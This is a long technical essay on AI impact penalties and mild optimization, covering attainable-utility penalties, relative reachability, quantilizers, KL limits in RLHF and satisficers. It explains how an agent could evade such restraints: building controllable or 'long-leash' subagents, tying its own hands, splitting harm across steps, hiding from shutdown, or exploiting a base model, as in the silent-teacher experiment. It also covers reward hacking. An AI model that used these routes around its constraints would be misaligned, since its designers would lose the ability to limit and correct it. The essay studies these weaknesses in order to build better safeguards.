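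D = E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(actual state) − φᵢ(baseline state) | ]

Each φᵢ is one of the facts, expressed as a number. The formula has no term for the agent or its options, so the measure is non-indexical.

A few auxiliary goals are a poor substitute for such a list. Armstrong and Levinstein meant their questions to detect any expansionist move by the AI. In the corridor with the teleporters, the auxiliary goal covers only the red button. A subagent may not press the button, but it may learn to teleport, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

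In some layouts, the agent even incurs the smallest penalty by using a subagent. Without the one-way door, the penalty also applies near the end of the winding corridor, because those last squares are within eight moves of the red button. Every route the agent could walk then incurs a penalty, while sending a subagent incurs none, so the penalty meant to restrain the agent gives it a reason to build one.

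### A penalty on losing power

Reverse the penalty, so that it covers only losses of ability, and the subagent is far less useful. Armstrong moves the red button to a spot off the winding corridor, 15 moves from the start:

D = max(0, γ¹⁵ − V_R)

The agent now has to stay within 15 moves of the button. It can walk the winding corridor without penalty, but the short one would take it too far away. It could also stay at home and send a subagent down the short corridor. This differs from the earlier escape because the agent at home can reach the red button as easily as before, and that is the ability the penalty protects.

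If the subagent has no legs, the agent must give it its own and can no longer reach the red button by itself. V_R then drops from γ¹⁵, about 0.21, to zero unless the subagent makes up for the loss. If an independent subagent doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns, V_R falls below the baseline and the agent is penalized. If it does, V_R stays the same or rises until the subagent arrives. But the button gives its reward only once, so V_R then drops to zero and stays there, and the agent is penalized 0.21 (times ω) on every later turn.

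The agent can avoid this by keeping control of the subagent. If the legged subagent obeys orders, the agent could always tell it to press the red button, so V_R doesn't fall even though the agent can't move. The agent can then order the subagent straight to the blue button, past the red one. The penalty requires only that the ability to press the red button be kept, and the two robots together have kept it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that an agent under a penalty that preserves its flexibility will likewise tend to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, where resources are limited and the future is uncertain.

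The difference between gains and losses is not an accident of the two maps. In a mathematical appendix, Armstrong proves a general version, and the proof is short. Let v(π_A, π_S) be the expected score on an auxiliary goal when the agent follows policy π_A and the subagent follows π_S, and let b be the baseline value. The agent has programmed the subagent to respond to its behaviour, and σ(π_A) is the response to π_A. The penalty depends on the agent's excess power:

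P_agent = max over π_A of v(π_A, σ(π_A)) − b

Designers care about the excess power of the two together:

P_pair = max over π_A and π_S of v(π_A, π_S) − b

P_pair is at least as large as P_agent, because its maximum covers every combination that P_agent's does, and more. A penalty on lost power shrinks as excess power grows, so a penalty based on the pair's power is never larger than the one applied to the agent. Keeping the agent's penalty low therefore keeps the pair's low too, and the limit extends to the subagent even though the formula has no term for it.

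For a penalty on gained power, the inequality doesn't stop P_pair from exceeding P_agent. When the subagent stands beside the red button in the first map, P_agent is 0 and P_pair is about 0.47. The penalty still limits how far the two robots actually raise the expected auxiliary score, though not how far they could raise it. This is because the policy π_A that the agent follows is one of those in the first maximum, so v(π_A, σ(π_A)) − b can't exceed P_agent.

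### A subagent on a long leash

AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's power, so the agent must avoid gaining power through a subagent it can command or losing power to one it can't. Armstrong's solution is a subagent that obeys only enough to keep the agent's power unchanged. Suppose the agent could originally reach the red button in eight turns and has given the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent stays within eight squares of the button and goes to it if the agent asks, but arrives after exactly eight turns. If it is three squares away, it waits five turns first. V_R is then still γ⁸, so the penalty is zero.

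Armstrong compares the agent to someone who must carry little cash without losing the ability to get more. That person can spend the cash and keep a bank card.

The appendix generalizes this to many auxiliary goals. The subagent first cripples the agent, with the agent's help, until the agent can only do ∅ or make a request of the form "please increase goal k". The subagent must then meet two conditions. If the agent does ∅, the subagent must keep every goal from rising above its baseline value. If the agent makes a request, the subagent must be able to raise that goal to its baseline value, and it should stop there to avoid a penalty for exceeding it. More power makes the second condition easier to meet, so a penalty on change in the agent's power can encourage the subagent to gain power of its own.

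At the extreme, Armstrong imagines the original agent boxed up inside the subagent, never speaking. The subagent has promised to obey the original agent in circumstances that will never arise. Apart from that promise, the subagent is the same agent with fewer restrictions.

### What survives under each measure

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* evaluates three impact measures. The stepwise column applies when inaction rollouts are not used, but the last column is the better guide when they are.

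| Measure | What it penalizes | Can the agent build a subagent? | Neutralized, stepwise inaction baseline? | Neutralized, inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in listed facts about the world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Loss of the agent's ability to reach states | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Any change in the agent's attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

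Twenty billion questions works under the inaction baseline because a change in the closing price in Shanghai counts the same whichever robot causes it. It fails under the stepwise baseline because the two states being compared are identical, so their closing prices are too, and there is no difference to penalize. A measure that doesn't refer to the agent can therefore still fail if its baseline depends on the agent's latest action.

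Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, averages the drop in reachability over all states:

D = average over states x of max(0, R(baseline; x) − R(actual; x))

Here R(y; x) is how easily the agent can get from y to x, with a discount for each step. The formula is safe according to Armstrong's proof because it counts only losses, not because it measures states instead of goals. Relative reachability would have the same gap as AUP if it used absolute differences, and AUP would not have the gap if it counted only losses.

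Dropping the penalty on gains would remove the part of AUP meant to keep the agent correctable, which is also the part a subagent gets around. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects people to shut it down can keep its attainable utility high by hiding from them. Hiding is a gain compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The "No" for relative reachability means that a subagent doesn't defeat the measure, but the measure may still permit most of what designers feared. Naiff and Goel point out that it doesn't stop an agent from gaining power, and a very powerful agent can do drastic things to the world while keeping every state within its reach. They expect extra power to weaken twenty billion questions less, because its list covers what happened and not what the agent can still do.

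### From the grid to richer worlds

Some of these results don't depend on the grid. The stepwise penalty is zero after ∅ in any deterministic world, and the inequality between P_agent and P_pair holds whenever the measure takes a maximum over the agent's policies. The argument that having a subagent needn't incur a penalty is also general, but it assumes that the agent builds the subagent in one action, that the subagent can read the agent's policy, and that the subagent has a suitable response to every auxiliary goal.

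Armstrong shows that, in hand-made worlds with one auxiliary goal and the parts close by, an agent can build a subagent piece by piece without being penalized along the way. For more complex cases, Armstrong argues that nobody has proved it impossible and that a superintelligent agent would probably find a way. Armstrong concedes that this step is the most open to criticism, and the "Probably" in the table reflects that. The lack of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that an agent could do this, especially since parts and energy used for a subagent are no longer available for other goals. The subagent has to compensate its maker for them, and with many auxiliary goals it must get the compensation right for each.

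The agent doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero, though. A designer who wants any useful work has to set the penalty low enough that the agent will still carry out some useful plan, and building the subagent only has to incur a smaller penalty than that plan. Armstrong adds that ordinary actions raise some attainable utilities and lower others with little precision, while an intelligent subagent can adjust them one by one. If so, a penalty with many auxiliary goals might favour building a subagent, because few other actions could keep so many attainable utilities steady at once. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that adding more auxiliary goals would solve the problem.

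*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, but replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. Armstrong's argument would still apply if the scoring functions measured what the agent itself could do. If they scored the state of the world instead, the result for twenty billion questions would be more relevant.

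### An agent that ties its own hands

The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong came to see building a subagent as a special case of this. In the first map, suppose the agent can disable its ability to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor past the red button, and V_R never rises because the agent can't turn toward the button. The penalty on gained power stays at zero, even though the agent hasn't built anything.

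Another example in the series puts numbers on this for the stepwise baseline with absolute differences. A robot starts 8 moves from a blue button worth r and 7 moves from a red button that defines the penalty, with weight p. The short route to the blue button passes within 3 moves of the red one. Going closer and then away again costs 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). A long route of 46 moves takes the robot as far as 30 moves from the red button and back, at a cost of 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰). But the robot can also block itself from moving south, the direction of the red button, for the next n turns. The block reduces its ability at once and costs p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). After that, walking past the red button makes no difference, because the robot would have to wait for the block to end anyway. With r = 2, p = 1, γ = 0.9 and n = 40:

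| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block south for 40 turns, then short route | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The robot does best by restricting its own actions. The advantage is small and depends on the numbers, and at γ = 0.99 the same 40-turn block would lose the robot more than it gained. Oddly, the robot rules out going south, which it would never do anyway, because the penalty counts going south as an option. This differs from people locking away biscuits to guard against something they might really do later.

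Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent because it gains by constraining its future self. A later post in the series attributes this to the penalty measure, which contains a maximum over the agent's own policies, so shrinking the set of policies changes the score. The stepwise baseline's reset every turn is not the cause, since the inaction baseline creates the same motive. A penalty that depends only on the current and previous states, with no such maximum, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to shrink the set. Whether the agent counts as time-inconsistent also depends on how the designer describes the restriction. A designer can record "cannot go south" as a shorter list of actions or as a fact about the state in which going south has no effect. Under the second description the agent is formally consistent, but it still puts itself into the state where it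 cannot go south.

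## The case for limiting the whole policy instead of each decision

Armstrong's subagent gets around a penalty because the penalty measures what the subagent's maker could do. A quantilizer instead limits how much more probable an action can become than it is under trusted behaviour, without measuring ability or impact. This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody has listed, but only for one draw. If an agent draws afresh at every decision, the guarantee can weaken by another factor each time, so several researchers would apply the limit to the agent's whole policy.

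### What one draw guarantees

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under a quantilizer, which draws only from the best fraction q of D. With the cutoff at the point in the ranking where that fraction ends,

Q(a) = D(a)/q above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 below it

The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a)/q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the score leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Then

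E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q

MIRI explains that the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on D when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know the cost function c for these bounds to hold.

Conversely, if a designer wants this bound to hold for every possible c, no action's probability may exceed D(a)/q, because all the harm might lie in the one action that does. Under that ceiling, the agent gets the best expected score by filling the top-ranked actions up to the ceiling, which makes it a quantilizer. Carey points out that many other mixtures of imitation and optimization have no bound. For example, in a continuous range of actions, an agent that picks the single best action for a weighted sum of the two may choose one that had probability zero under D.

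The guarantee has two conditions. First, the score can omit harms but not unlimited benefits. Carey proves that if the score can err without limit in both directions, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Second, actions drawn from D must do little harm on average. If ordinary human actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly, the benefits may offset the harms when humans act, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q without keeping the benefits.

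### What repetition does

If an agent makes many independent decisions and their harms simply add up, repetition does not weaken the limit on its harm relative to humans. If an agent handles a thousand unrelated refunds at q = 0.1, its expected harm on each is at most ten times that of human clerks, so its total expected harm is also at most ten times theirs.

Some harms need a particular combination of steps, each of them ordinary. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the ratios multiply:

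Q(a₁) · … · Q(aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ · D(a₁) · … · D(aₙ)

Suppose q = 0.1 and a plan has ten steps, each of which people take 10% of the time, so that they carry out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. If each step is the top-ranked tenth at its own decision, an agent limited one decision at a time takes all ten with certainty and never breaks its limit. If the agent instead draws a complete ten-step plan from the best tenth of plans, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it is for people, so this one has a probability of at most one in a billion.

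Taylor compared the two methods in a small game where the agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. D is uniform, and q is 1/8. Drawing each number separately gives two numbers above 0.875, while drawing them jointly gives any pair that adds up to at least 1.5. Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875, which happens in one of 64 draws from D. Separate draws cause harm every time, 64 times as often as D. Joint draws cause it one time in eight, 8 times as often as D. The joint method earns less on average, about 1.67 against 1.88, because its limit is stricter. If q is 1/64 for the pair, both methods allow harm to be up to 64 times as likely as under D, and the joint method earns slightly more.

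A second example from Taylor combines action splitting with building a subagent. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and D is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million bits it runs the result as a program. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely as under D, but together the trades can encode the source code of a dangerous AI, which coin tosses would produce with a probability of 2 to the power of minus one million.

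Taylor's intuition was that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous, and Taylor hoped to find a condition on costs that would permit it while ruling out the trading program. The intuition is reasonable for an agent that scores each decision on its own merits, because every step of a harmful combination would have to rank high by coincidence. But an agent that ranks actions by their long-run consequences will rank each step toward a harmful combination high if the combination as a whole scores well.

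A draw at q = 0.1 gives the agent log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of choice over what happens. Ten separate draws give it about 33 bits, while a single draw over whole plans gives it only about 3.3 bits for everything it does. A per-decision quantilizer therefore has the same weakness as Turner's epochs, which is that the agent's budget keeps renewing.

Drawing from whole policies is hard in practice because nobody can write out D for every policy. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build. Carey approximated one using recordings of people playing through three simulated tasks. For each task, a network learned to imitate only the complete recordings with the best proxy scores. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for moving forward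 and staying up.

Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, so these results aren't evidence against the theorem, but they give little reason to expect a large gain over imitation in practice.

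### Limiting the time spent in each state

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy proposed quantilal control, a version that needs no list of policies. It bounds how much the agent's occupancy measure can differ from that of a trusted policy σ. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative and averages at most 1 under σ. If the agent's share of time in every state is at most M times σ's share, its expected penalty is at most M, by the same reasoning as for a single draw. The worst case reaches M when the whole penalty sits on the state with the highest ratio. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore chooses π to maximize

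E[R under Z_π] − η · exp D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ)

where D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_σ) = ln max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the second term is just the largest ratio, multiplied by a weight η that the designer sets.

Suppose human operators let the water in the tank stand 10 centimetres above its starting level 0.1% of the time. An agent that kept it there half the time would have a ratio of 500 and a penalty of 500η. The penalty is the same whether the agent raised the water in one step, in twenty half-centimetre steps, or by switching on a pump and doing nothing afterwards, because the formula counts the time spent in each state rather than the actions taken.

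Kosoy proves that, with the usual constant discount γ per step, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. Linear programming finds the guaranteed value, and an extension of the method finds an exact policy. Both take polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so planning under this limit is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

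These results assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, that the world has finitely many states, and that harm adds up over single states. The last assumption matters most for combined harms. If the trading program's state records only the latest trade, an agent spelling out dangerous code spends about half its time in each state, as it would if it chose trades by coin toss, and the ratio stays near 1. The limit works if the state includes the whole file, because σ almost never reaches the state containing that code. But a file of n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would take too long. Kosoy left unknown environments, partly hidden states and continuous states for later work.

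### Adding up small divergences

Developers of language models already limit departures from trusted behaviour, with a different formula. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's distribution p from a base distribution b is

KL(p ‖ b) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x)/b(x) )

This is the average, over what the agent does, of the logarithm of the ratio that a quantilizer caps. Its unit is the nat. If the agent always does what b does one time in ten, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Over an episode, the probabilities of successive choices multiply, so their logarithms add. The chain rule for KL divergence follows:

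KL(whole episode) = E[ Σₜ KL(agent's choice at step t ‖ base choice at step t) ]

Small divergences therefore add up to large ones. Suppose a tank operator tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to raise or lower the water by 0.5 centimetres, while an agent making the same choice raises it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.02 nats per step, or 2 nats over 100 steps. Over those 100 steps, the agent raises the water by 10 centimetres on average. The probability of a rise at least that large is about 54% under the agent, compared with about 3% under the operator.

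Even with a fixed total, a KL limit is looser than a quantilizer. A quantilizer over whole plans with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats and carries out the one-in-ten-billion combination with a probability of at most one in a billion. Another agent with a limit of 2.3 nats can carry it out about 12% of the time if it otherwise behaves like the base policy. The KL divergence averages the log-ratio, so it can stay low despite a very high ratio in some episodes if behaviour in the rest is ordinary.

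*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write text that a learned reward model scores highly. The score comes at the end of the response, but a penalty applies at each token, a word or piece of a word. The penalty is proportional to the log-ratio between the model's probability for that token and a reference model's. Because these penalties add up, they in effect limit how far the whole response departs from the reference model. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that for the summed penalties to match a whole-response penalty exactly, both calculations must use the same distribution over complete responses, including where they end, and the same next-token probabilities. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the discount factor γ is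 1. A smaller γ reduces the penalty for later departures.

As with Turner's penalty, adding up the penalties on each token removes the gain from splitting a departure over many tokens, but it also creates an incentive to do more in fewer steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models that learn without an answer key and are rewarded when their answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Changing a whole chain of reasoning adds a penalty at every token, while changing only the final answer adds a penalty at just a few. The paper argues that training therefore favours collapsing onto one agreed answer and leaving the reasoning mostly unchanged.

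The code may also fail to apply the limit the designer wrote down. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and found that one simple way of computing the penalty's gradient doesn't enforce the penalty, whatever its weight. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that an unbiased estimate of the whole-response divergence can still produce biased gradients, which can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

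### Insulin, traffic and tomatoes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers should penalize changes in the occupancy measure instead of changes in the action probabilities. Its clearest example is a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin, and the agent learns to give slightly less insulin at each decision than the base policy does. Over many decisions, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This is action splitting in a trained system, although the agent isn't trying to evade anything.

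They start from a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward, with correlation r above zero, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking is what happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They then prove a lower bound, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

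Here χ² is one less than the average ratio of the agent's occupancy measure to the base policy's, with the average taken over what the agent visits. Kosoy's formula uses the largest ratio instead of the average. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

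Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a bound in general. This is consistent with the chain rule, by which the sum of per-step divergences limits the whole episode. The penalty they compare with is a discounted average over steps, and at γ = 0.99 a small average can correspond to a discounted total a hundred times as large. A slight change of action in one state can also make a bad state much more likely later.

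They tested both kinds of penalty in simulations of traffic control, lockdown policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. For each penalty, the table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best variant at its best setting. Higher numbers are better.

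| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The difference is largest for glucose, where the action penalty did no better than the base policy and the occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible gain. In traffic the two penalties performed similarly, and a state-only χ² variant of the occupancy penalty did worse than the action penalty. Each penalty's weight was chosen using the true reward, which a designer couldn't see. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

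An occupancy penalty is harder to compute because nobody can calculate the ratio directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio. The limit is only as reliable as that estimate. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the whole response counts as a single action, so the two penalties are the same. They differ when developers train a model over long conversations or with tools.

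*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this work by training against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy's correlation. This approach is similar to Kosoy's worst-case penalty, and its objective closely resembles the one Laidlaw and colleagues derived from their bound.

### Paying once to fall silent

A limit on the whole policy is only as good as the base policy it refers to. In practice, the base policy is a model of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can exploit the difference between that model and the people themselves.

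An ideal imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how its human demonstrators behave, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts the pursuit of maximum reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's. Once the event occurs, the agent can follow the second hypothesis with a total divergence from the imitator of about 20 · ln 2, or 14 nats, however long it goes on acting. The extra bits only have to describe the event, the goal and the score the agent is aiming for. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which provably happens extremely slowly.

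A budget for the agent's whole lifetime stops it from getting a new allowance at each step, but it doesn't stop a single switch to a bad policy that is simple to describe. The paper's experiment shows such a switch in a language model, Mixtral. The model played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the replies of a student, played by an untrained copy. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a workable weight, because a high-reward strategy outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that can't exceed a set divergence for the whole episode.

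With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token transcript (about 0.08 nats per token), the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Once both sides have said nothing a few times, the base model assigns a higher probability to more silence, so the teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

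A divergence of 10 nats would let the agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 tries. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from the human data than from the base model trained to imitate it. Lengthening the episodes with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

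The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a human for help. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, as it is with high probability, then any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrators, and anything they would never do stays at probability zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so this part of the proposal remains untested.

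### Tasks that nobody has done

Limits on the whole policy may be too strict to be useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) takes a language model trained on human text as the base distribution. A single sample from it is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution.

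Suppose people would succeed at some task once in a billion attempts. For the agent to succeed half the time, 1/q must be at least 500 million. With 1/q that high, the guarantee also permits any catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base to become 50% likely. The limit helps only if the catastrophe is much rarer than success under the base. The obvious method, taking 1/q samples and keeping the best, would also need 500 million samples. Jermyn adds that very rare samples from a language model may not resemble people at all, and might include an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

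A per-decision limit avoids this objection because selection compounds across decisions, but that compounding also makes the limit unsafe. A hundred choices, each from the best 1%, can lead to an outcome with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. A cure for cancer may require an outcome that unlikely, but the guarantee is meaningless for behaviour so different from what humans do.

Some defenders accept the restriction. A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are for tasks where the training distribution is safe and the agent doesn't have to filter it very hard. MIRI's summary mentions a more ambitious option, "targeted impact", in which the quantilizer has a low impact in some restricted domain but not overall. Jermyn could not see how this differed from ordinary quantilization, since it seemed to lead to the same algorithm. Cohen and colleagues expect their pessimistic version to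 allow decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but concede they have no way to reach the highest levels of performance.

Others would change the base distribution. A designer can ask the language model for the work of an extremely capable person, but a very capable biologist is also more likely to invent something with terrible side effects. Another commenter suggested training the model on the agent's best outputs, so that its idea of ordinary good research improves over time. Jermyn preferred this to asking for superhuman work directly, but thought it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a dangerous system. If each round draws from the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, ten rounds can make an output up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the original human distribution, so limits on each round compound just as limits on each decision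 do.

The severity of the objection also depends on what the limit compares. A limit on whole sequences treats any new sequence as improbable, however harmless its parts. An occupancy limit is more lenient, because a plan that nobody has carried out may pass only through familiar states, such as healthy glucose levels. It still forbids states that the base policy never reaches, where the ratio is infinite. Its leniency comes from ignoring the order of states, so it also allows the trading program that spells out its code one ordinary trade at a time, unless the states record enough history.

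## The case for limits that extend to whatever the agent builds

Even a limit on the whole policy may let an agent start a machine that has no limit. If people sometimes build such machines, building one is part of the base distribution and may be among the behaviours that score best. Some researchers therefore argue that a limit has to cover whatever the agent builds. They start from the premise that an agent whose own optimization is limited often has no reason to care whether its helpers are limited too.

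### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the target is 9 paperclips, so the agent is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong compares a world where some agent A maximizes the utility function U with a world where A only satisfices:

E[U, if A maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if A satisfices U]

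The inequality holds because a maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. It can fail if others punish the agent for being a maximizer. Otherwise, if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, a maximizer given the same problem would reach it too. When the plan is complicated and building a maximizer is simple, the satisficer can succeed more easily by building the maximizer.

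This shows that a satisficer may build a maximizer, but not that it has any reason to prefer one. Several commenters objected that a satisficer already at its target gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. Another replied with a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by making that change. A game-show contestant with a target of 9 paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, but gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, so she expects 9.

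The example assumes that she decides one move at a time. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the first offer and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. But she would then play exactly as a maximizer does.

Simple fixes to the satisficer create other problems. A designer could require that expected utility never fall below the target once the agent has reached it. Armstrong answered that the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because new information could lower its expected utility. A designer could also make the agent stop once it reaches the target, but a helper it had built to gather resources might keep running unsupervised.

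Some agents that aren't maximizers have a reason to avoid becoming one. One commenter described an agent that succeeds only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot that range, so this agent prefers to stay as it is. Armstrong returned to such exceptions in his 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers*. A more general example is an agent that maximizes f(E[U]), where f rises up to some point and then falls.

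An upper bound of this kind rules out building a maximizer with certainty, but the agent can still take a small chance of building one. Suppose a maximizer would make 1,000 paperclips and doing nothing would make none. If the agent uses a random device to build the maximizer with a probability of 1%, the expected number of paperclips is 10, which is within the permitted range.

### Approving of other ways to decide

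*Mild optimization*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the goal as an agent that paints one car pink when asked to and then stops. The article calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and reflectively stable if it also avoids plans that would get around its restraint, whether by rewriting itself or by building something unrestrained. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it approves of many other methods besides its own.

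The satisficer's rule also permits extreme plans. If it requires at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car, a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 qualifies, no matter how much of the world it uses up.

Extra optimization can also come from devices much simpler than an agent. A thermostat does a small amount of optimization by keeping part of the environment at a chosen temperature. Within the agent's own reasoning, a step that takes the top-ranked option is as easy to write as one that takes a random high-ranking option. According to the article, a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if all its reasoning runs on fixed algorithms that don't maximize and it sets up nothing in the environment more complicated than a pocket calculator.

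A ban on building agents would therefore solve only part of the problem. The article instead proposes that the optimizing power of anything the agent creates, deliberately or as a side effect, should count as the agent's own. The agent could then build a helper as mild as itself, but not a hard optimizer, even if building one took little effort. This is the clearest statement of the case for extending limits to what an agent builds, but it leaves open how to measure optimizing power.

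### When a quantilizer builds an optimizer

A quantilizer has some protection that a satisficer lacks. Suppose it draws one complete policy at the start and follows it from then on. Let C be the average harm under the base distribution, and let H be the harm that results when a policy builds a dangerous optimizer. Such policies can't have a base probability above C/H, because otherwise they alone would push the average harm above C. The quantilizer makes them at most 1/q times as likely, so

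P(the agent builds a dangerous optimizer) ≤ C / (q · H)

With C = 1, H = 1,000,000 and q = 0.01, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to define an optimizer or a subagent, because H includes the harm whichever machine causes it. In this sense the quantilizer is reflectively stable, as long as C is small.

That condition is hard to check. Measuring C directly would require running the base policy many times, and some of those runs would include its most dangerous behaviour. If the base distribution is broad and favours simple programs, policies that build optimizers may not be rare. They also tend to score well, so they could make up most of the top fraction from which the agent draws.

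Using human behaviour as the base distribution helps keep an agent from rewriting itself as a maximizer, since people can't do that to themselves. But people can build successors. Suppose that on some task they build a quantilizer 1% of the time and a maximizer 1% of the time, and that policies with the maximizer score highest. An agent with q = 0.01 then builds the maximizer every time, 100 times as often as people do, which is the most the guarantee allows. MIRI's reply is that a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. That depends partly on what people build, so the reply becomes less reassuring as they build more optimizers.

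An agent can also choose its actions one at a time and keep this protection if it draws each action from the same distribution over complete policies, given what it has done so far. This is equivalent to drawing a complete policy at the start. But if the agent quantilizes afresh at every step, the increases in probability multiply for any harmful combination of ordinary steps, and building a maximizer can be such a combination.

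The safer method takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to know how each action fits into complete policies before it can give that action the right probability. A practical agent needs to choose its next few actions with much less computation, but if it uses an approximation that looks only a few steps ahead, the bound may no longer hold.

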